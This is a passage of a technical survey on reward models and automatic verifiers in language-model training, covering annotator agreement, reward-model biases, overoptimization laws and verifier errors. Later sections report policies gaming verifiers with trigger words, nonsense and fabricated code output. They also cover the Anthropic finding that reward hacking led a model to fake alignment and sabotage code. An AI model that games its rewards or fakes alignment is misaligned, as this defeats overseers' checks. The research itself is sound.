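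$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]$$

Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

### How often annotators agree

Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, judged 5,651 pairs of the research reports mentioned above, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so researchers often report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.43. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35).

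*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels, which record the majority vote of the three experts. That is right if 43% of the pairs are obvious and the experts choose at random on the rest, because a model could then match the labels on all of the first group and half of the second. But the experts would agree equally often if each picked the better report 83% of the time on every pair. A model that always picked the better report would then match the majority vote 92% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore does not show how much a reward model could still improve.

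Other recent figures are similar. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others. The other five had a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

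Some papers report much higher agreement, but only after discarding the judgments that differed most. Wang and colleagues give a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones. They kept the three closest judgments for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the same series, reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after keeping only the three annotators most in agreement. Some of that rise would occur even with random answers, because if five people each toss a coin, at least three always get the same result. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found 0.39 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.27 in another dataset with four annotators per pair.

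Annotators can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-identical items that one annotator had scored more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the share was 36%. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored two differently worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

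Random slips would average out over many annotators, but these inconsistencies leaned in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that simple inattention was not the cause. However, their evidence comes from numerical ratings, and they acknowledge that choosing between two responses is sometimes easier. They also have not shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Consistency checks also fail to detect differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent but will measure something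 different from a colleague who reads it as "comforting".

### What reward models pick up besides quality

A reward model learns whatever predicts the annotators' choices. OpenAI's labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained policy ended up writing summaries of the greatest length allowed. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% once OpenAI controlled for length, so most of the gain did not come from length. The problem was the labelers' preference for longer summaries, which the reward model had learned correctly.

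In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of a current leaderboard and one older. They used questions with known answers, which makes it possible to separate style from correctness.

| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct answer of about 170 or 480 words, each against a wrong answer | The older model favors the long version; several newer ones penalize it |
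| Hedging | A correct answer that opens with an expression of doubt | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average |
| Position | The correct option placed at different points in a list | Differences of 2% to 28% between positions |
| Agreement with the user | The user suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | The user's answer wins in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Model style | Correlation of the score with how typical the text is of a given language model | About 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models |

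The result for length shows that correcting a bias can go too far. The newer reward models were trained on datasets curated to counter a preference for long answers, and some now score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The penalty for hedging most directly affects reasoning. Confident answers scored higher even when they were wrong, so training on these scores rewards a policy for sounding sure. The accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized similarly reward guessing.

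Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases toward length, confidence and position without retraining it. They averaged the model's internal activations over responses with a feature, such as hedging, subtracted the average over responses without it, and removed the component of the activations along the resulting direction. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed close to its original 70.1%. The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because weakening agreement with users who were wrong also weakened agreement with users who were right.

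*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that the spurious features in a reward model are correlated, so penalizing only one redirects the policy toward another. For example, if long answers also tend to flatter the user and sound confident, a policy that can no longer gain from length can still gain from flattery and confidence.

### When a higher score makes the model worse

Training adjusts the policy to get higher scores from the reward model, and the longer it continues, the more of the gains come from the reward model's mistakes. The score, or proxy reward, keeps rising, while the intended reward rises at first, levels off and then falls, a pattern researchers call overoptimization. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting because an overoptimized policy also gets high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer measure what people want.

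In an example OpenAI published, a policy trained too hard against the reward model summarized a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in abuse. Labelers liked the summaries best when their predicted reward roughly matched that of the top 1% of human-written summaries, and quality declined beyond that point.

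The first careful measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, play the part of the humans. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed

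$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are fitted constants. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. Because the divergence is the square of $d$, spending four times the best budget cancels the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt and then confirmed its prediction with 60,000.

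Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. Repetition helped much less here than in pretraining, where the first few passes are nearly as good as fresh text.

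Noise in the scores cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward still rises, but more slowly. For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse in the region the policy moves toward. DPO has the same problem even though it does not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates for DPO and related methods followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning.

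### How much gain a set of comparisons allows

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and derive it from a simplified model. There is a large universe of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$, so a larger $p$ means that different prompts share more of their answers and that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. The learner sees $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowing which prompt will come, and picks an admissible response. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. For any policy with a divergence of at most $K$ from it, the average gain in true reward satisfies

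$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives a limit from $K$ and another from $M$. Because the reference policy chooses without regard to reward, the reward of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality bounds how far a change of $K$ nats can raise an average, and for every positive number $t$ it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

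The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the most that any policy can gain with that budget, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

The limit from $M$ comes from counting. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which an average of $2pM$ are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields an average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than to find the best of the admissible responses that appear in the data. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that best response exceeds the average, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

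$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and its smallest value is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. The argument holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so a better method of fitting the reward model cannot raise the bound.

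With $p = 0.01$, the bound takes these values:

| Comparisons ($M$) | Budget beyond which data are the limit, in nats | Largest possible gain | Best-of-$n$ with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.47σ | 56 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26σ | about 550 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ | about 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ | about 54,000 |

A developer with 10,000 comparisons who sets $K$ at 3 can gain at most 2.45σ. Raising $K$ to 5.3 lifts the limit to 3.26σ, but raising it to 20 lifts the limit no further and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the limit by just 37% and the useful budget by 4.6 nats. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase.

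The table can't be used to set $K$ for a particular training run. Nobody can measure $p$ directly, and a tenfold error in $p$ shifts the answer as much as a tenfold change in the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a PPO run may need a much larger $K$ to reach the same point. Finally, the model treats rewards as independent, whereas a real reward model starts from a pretrained network and can generalize from a comparison between two proofs to similar proofs.

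Developers may not reach this upper bound. Aouad and colleagues show how to come close by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which takes at least 80,000 comparisons when $p = 0.01$. A similar guarantee, with a smaller constant, holds when the labels are noisy in the way that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

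### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the gold scores. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, had a small model write 600 responses to each, and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, for 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, increasing the optimization pressure and recording the highest gold score the proxy reached before the score declined.

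The peaks fell close to a straight line when plotted against $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels and best-of-$n$ sampling, this line had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for a line in $M$. Across all three proxy sizes, the $R^2$ for the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ was between 0.970 and 0.992 with noise-free labels. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it was between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. Results were almost the same when they replaced best-of-$n$ with the exponential formula for $\pi^*$ given earlier.

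This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the proposed law. A statistical test favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of $M$, so telling them apart would take far more data. The fit also has two free constants, so it tests how the gain grows but not whether its size matches the bound. The gold scores for the four prompts the researchers examined were not normally distributed, which suggests that the law does not depend closely on normality. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges and actual policy training to later work.

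### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

The bound limits the gain but does not rule out losses. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimize without limit. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it leaves the owner worse off. Leaving things out is harmless only if everything omitted together matters less than any one thing included.

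Language models sample from many possible responses, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a proxy ranks them correctly but gives them 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true average of 0.6 and a proxy average of 0.4. A policy that gives the best and worst responses half the time each averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the second policy higher even though the first is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies with random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is trivial, meaning it gives all policies the same value. The same holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. If the set of policies is finite, however, unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward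 always exist.

This result concerns what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never come near either policy or the loss would be tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behavior, and counts the result as reward hacking only if it is worse than the base policy. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward has peaked and started to fall has not yet hacked its reward if it still does better than the original model. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and should test the trained policy before using it.

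### Ensembles, pessimism and early stopping

One way to limit the damage is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Suppose three of them give a familiar response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0.5, 3.0 and 4.0. The strange response has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but the lower minimum, so a policy trained on the minimum avoids the strange response. This is a form of pessimism, which means scoring a response at the low end of what the evidence supports. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can fail while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses.

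An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, so taking the minimum of their scores would leave that bias in place. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found more generally that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Early stopping ends training before the decline begins. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Lambert lists larger policies as another remedy, because they can raise the reward while moving less far from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues' results give this less support, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked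 at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

To know when to stop training, developers need a measure other than the score they are optimizing. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the other. A held-out reward model detects errors that come from the particular comparisons in the training half, but not a preference for length or flattery that is present in both halves. To detect such a shared preference, developers need fresh human judgments or tasks whose answers they can check.

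## Checking answers and programs automatically

In RLVR, a response usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check against an answer key or a set of tests, and 0 if it fails. The checking programs make mistakes, and the effect on training depends more on the kind of mistake than on the number.

### From a response to a score

A verifier for mathematics first extracts the final answer, often from a box required by the prompt. It then normalizes the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and other formatting. Finally, it compares the result with the reference as text, as a number within some tolerance or as an algebraic expression. If the model writes "0.50" and the reference is "1/2", a text comparison rejects the answer but a numerical comparison accepts it.

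*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is an error. Four common verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were settings of the same software library, yet they disagreed on about half of the cases. With the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for a real training run. One verifier also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a difference of one part in 10,000, which means it accepts 20,001 when the answer is 20,000 but rejects 5,001 when the answer is 5,000.

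For code, the verifier runs the program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It accepts any program that passes, even one that fails on untested inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

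A language model can also judge whether a response agrees with the reference answer, which helps with pairs such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based mathematics verifiers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. The verifiers missed more when the answers came from stronger models. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the trained model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

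Errors can also occur before and after the comparison. The reference answer may be wrong, or the extraction step may pick up the wrong part of the response. In agentic tasks, where the model can edit files and run commands, the policy may be able to alter the tests. A formal proof checker makes far fewer mistakes, but it certifies only the statement written in its formal language, which may not match the intended one.

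### How much of the signal survives

Two numbers describe how often a verifier errs. The false-positive rate $\rho^{+}$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate $\rho^{-}$ is the probability that it rejects a right one. Suppose for now that errors depend only on whether the response is right, and that a share $s$ of the policy's responses to a question are right. A right response then has an expected reward of $1-\rho^{-}$ and a wrong one has $\rho^{+}$, so the average over all responses is

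$$s(1-\rho^{-}) + (1-s)\rho^{+} = \rho^{+} + sJ, \qquad J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

Group-based training subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves a right response with an expected advantage of $(1-s)J$ and a wrong one with $-sJ$. With a perfect verifier these would be $1-s$ and $-s$, so the verifier's errors multiply the learning signal by $J$. The factor $J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

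Gupta and Joshi quote error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, which gives $J = 1 - 0 - 0.104 = 0.896$. A language model acting as verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which gives $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.502$, just over half of the signal that a perfect verifier would provide.

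GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. The last column below shows the resulting gap between the expected advantages of right and wrong responses, assuming a large group and a question that the policy answers correctly a quarter of the time.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Gap in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.31 |
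| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 2.15 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.588 | 1.58 |
| Language model as verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 1.01 |

The last two verifiers have similar values of $J$, but the one whose errors are mostly false negatives keeps much more of the signal. On a hard question, false positives push the acceptance rate toward one half, where the standard deviation is largest and the advantages shrink most. On an easy question, the effect is reversed. Rad and colleagues tested this on code with $J$ at 0.3 in both cases. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for training without errors.

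When the two rates are known, the adjusted reward $(r-\rho^{+})/J$ restores the average signal, with an expected value of 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. For the language model in the table, an acceptance becomes 1.32 and a rejection −0.67. GRPO would cancel this adjustment, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Developers therefore have to apply it after the normalization. Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections, tested with real verifiers, produced gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward.

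### Learning from random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these advantages do over a whole training run. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong response to a question, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then under GRPO, in a simplified model without a KL penalty,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

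Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below. A smaller positive $J$ only makes them die out more slowly.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for the model trained on correct rewards. The model could still improve because reversing 40% of the rewards makes both error rates 0.4, which leaves $J$ at 0.2, above zero. When 50% of the rewards were reversed, making $J$ zero, training failed.

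In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used program tests as the reward. Reversing the rewards for up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one point on average. They are cautious about this result. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and performance dropped substantially at 40%.

The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they occur in individual responses or across the whole group of responses to a question. Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards in a group together and argued that errors in individual responses would do even less harm. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891 and reversing individual responses gave 0.864, compared with 0.900 without errors. The 0.864 score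 comes from only two runs. A plausible reason for the difference is that individual errors change the mean and standard deviation of a group's rewards, while reversing the whole group only changes the sign of every advantage.

There is also evidence that errors do more than slow training down. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments on grade-school mathematics that added errors to the reward and generated more responses per question to compensate. The gap in accuracy persisted despite a large increase in computation. Gupta and Joshi point out that the simplified model predicts full recovery only without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$, and more training does not close the gap.

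Some of the tolerance may come from the models rather than the method. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. They also trained the Qwen model by rewarding stock phrases that typically introduce a reasoning step, without checking the answer. It reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before its responses became so long that they ran out of space. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce most of the improvement, the result with 40% of rewards reversed is weak evidence that inaccurate verifiers are good enough. That result may mainly show how much the model could already do before reinforcement learning.

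### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The derivation of $J$ assumed that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is right. With most real verifiers, they also depend on what the response looks like. A policy can therefore learn to produce a format, word or length that the verifier wrongly accepts, whereas it couldn't learn to exploit purely random errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured the difference. They trained models on sums of several decimal numbers, where they could always compute the correct answer, and deliberately put errors into the verifier. For Qwen3-1.7B the results were as follows:

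| Error in the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain polite word | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain programming word | 0.6% |

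Wrongly rejecting one format had little effect, because the model learned to use another. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Such false negatives withhold reward from correct answers without rewarding incorrect ones.

The two trigger words had such different effects because each came with different behavior. The model opened its responses with the polite word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Nearly every response now earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped early. With the programming word, the model wrote something that looked like code, invented its output and gave that as the answer. Every such response earned a reward, so training replaced real arithmetic with made-up results.

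Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a pattern, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain it, calculated from correct rewards. In the earlier example of eight attempts, the two right ones each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If a phrase appears in four attempts, including both right ones, its conditional advantage is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4 = +0.58. If it appears only in wrong attempts, the value is −0.58. In their experiments, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and phrases with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training before the model could exploit them.

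Two of these phrases show that $J$ measured before training can be a poor guide to the outcome. The first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses and the second in 12.1%. Neither verifier rejected any right answers, so $J$ began above 0.8 in both cases, far higher than the 0.2 at which the model still learned in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Yet the model ended with an accuracy of 2% when the verifier accepted the first phrase and 68% when it accepted the second. As the policy learns to use the phrase, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls toward zero. The initial $J$ doesn't capture this change because it is measured only on the untrained model's responses.

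Policies also find triggers in verifiers that nobody has tampered with. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to verify answers, it recognized more correct answers in a test on stored responses. But during training, the policy learned to fool it with meaningless text, and the reward kept rising after the real accuracy had stopped improving. A verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much harder to fool in their tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a different model verifier in which 94% of the policy's responses became the same short opening phrase with no solution after it. Rule-based checkers also have weaknesses if they test only a by-product of the skill, and some models have learned to list the expected labels without finding the rule behind them.

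### Why weak tests can do little harm

Training on a weak set of program tests did little harm to performance on new tasks in one experiment, although the preceding evidence suggests it should be dangerous because the tests accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a larger set of about 105 per task. After 400 steps in each of five runs, the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. When both copies were scored on new tasks with the larger test set, the copy trained on weak tests was only 0.20 points behind, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

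Zhang examined 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger test set. About 48% were wrong, and in the other cases the larger test set was at fault. But such programs made up the same share of responses at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model was already writing them, so the policy had not learned to exploit the weak tests.

A small experiment suggests why. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on the 64 products of the digits from 2 to 9, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer for each product. The false-positive rate was therefore the same in every run, and they varied only how many products shared the same wrong answer. When each product had a different accepted wrong answer, the average share of wrong responses among the accepted ones fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When every product had the same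 one, that share ended at 16% and accuracy was 84%, compared with 97% in the first case.

All the products use the same network parameters, so training on one affects the others. A wrong answer becomes more likely with each product where it is accepted and less likely with each one where it is rejected. Training on the other products therefore counteracts an error that is rewarded on only one, but nothing counteracts an error that is rewarded on all of them. The effect disappeared when each product had its own parameters. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate. So the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number.

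The three main results are therefore compatible. Lv and colleagues' reversed rewards followed no pattern that a response could match. Zhang's weak tests followed a pattern, but the wrong programs they accepted differed from task to task. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a single word worked on every question, and the habit that came with it displaced the arithmetic. Weak tests may still be unsafe for larger models. Zhang trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and a stronger model may find a shortcut that works across many test sets, such as changing the tests.

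Errors in the answer key fall somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Zhu and Kang that used the model's own mistakes as the wrong reference answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The gradient correction described above did not help, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, because the errors were not random.

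### When cheating spreads beyond the task

A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that learning to cheat can damage more than the skill the reward was meant to teach. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or in extra training documents, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and attempting to sabotage code.

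Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training and, most surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third remedy, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct. This suggests that the harm comes less from the wrong code itself than from the model learning, by writing it, that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

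If that is right, most verifier errors should not have this effect. Zhang makes a similar point about the weak tests, which accepted honest but wrong attempts, although the experiment did not test for wider misconduct. The Anthropic result also began with a model that had been given information about cheating, so it shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often.

Later work has examined how models learn to cheat and whether training removes the behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues (2026), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, trained six models on another model's worked solutions, of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real accuracy collapsed. Selecting the solutions with a correct reward instead of the flawed one prevented this. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which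 training on a correct reward reduced cheating to 3% of responses, but the model kept the ability to cheat, so a low rate of visible cheating does not show that training has removed that ability.

### What to award for "I don't know"

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. An equivalent version needs no negative scores. Adding $t/(1-t)$ to all three scores and multiplying by $1-t$ gives 1 for a right answer, $t$ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. GRPO's advantages are the same in both versions. The award for declining to answer should therefore equal the confidence developers want the model to have before it answers. An award of 0.5 is equivalent to deducting one point for a wrong answer.

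Verifier errors shift this threshold. An answer with a chance $c$ of being right has an expected reward of $\rho^{+} + cJ$, so answering pays when

$$c > \frac{t-\rho^{+}}{J}$$

With an award of 0.5, the rule-based checker from the earlier table moves the threshold to 0.56 and the language model moves it to 0.33. Using that language model as the verifier would train the policy to answer even when it is probably wrong.

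A high award for declining is also risky early in training. If the policy solves a fifth of the problems and declining earns 0.75, declining earns more on average than trying. Once the policy declines on every attempt in a group, the advantages are zero and learning on that question stops. It would be safer to start with a low award and raise it as the policy improves.

The alternative is to have the model state its confidence $q$ with every answer. If $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be

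$$R = r - (q-r)^2$$

For an answer with a chance $c$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$c - c(1-q)^2 - (1-c)q^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(c-q)$, so the best choice is to state the true chance, $q = c$. The expected reward is then $c^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term in the formula for $R$, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

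*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) trained models with this reward. Their stated confidence became much more accurate and their answers were no less accurate, whereas training on plain right-or-wrong rewards made the stated confidence less accurate. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) used the simpler version, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and found fewer false statements than with a two-valued reward. Both methods depend on the verifier, because a policy trained this way learns how likely the verifier is to accept an answer. With the language model in the table as the verifier, the policy would learn to claim a confidence of 0.34 in an answer that has no chance of being right.

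### Auditing a verifier

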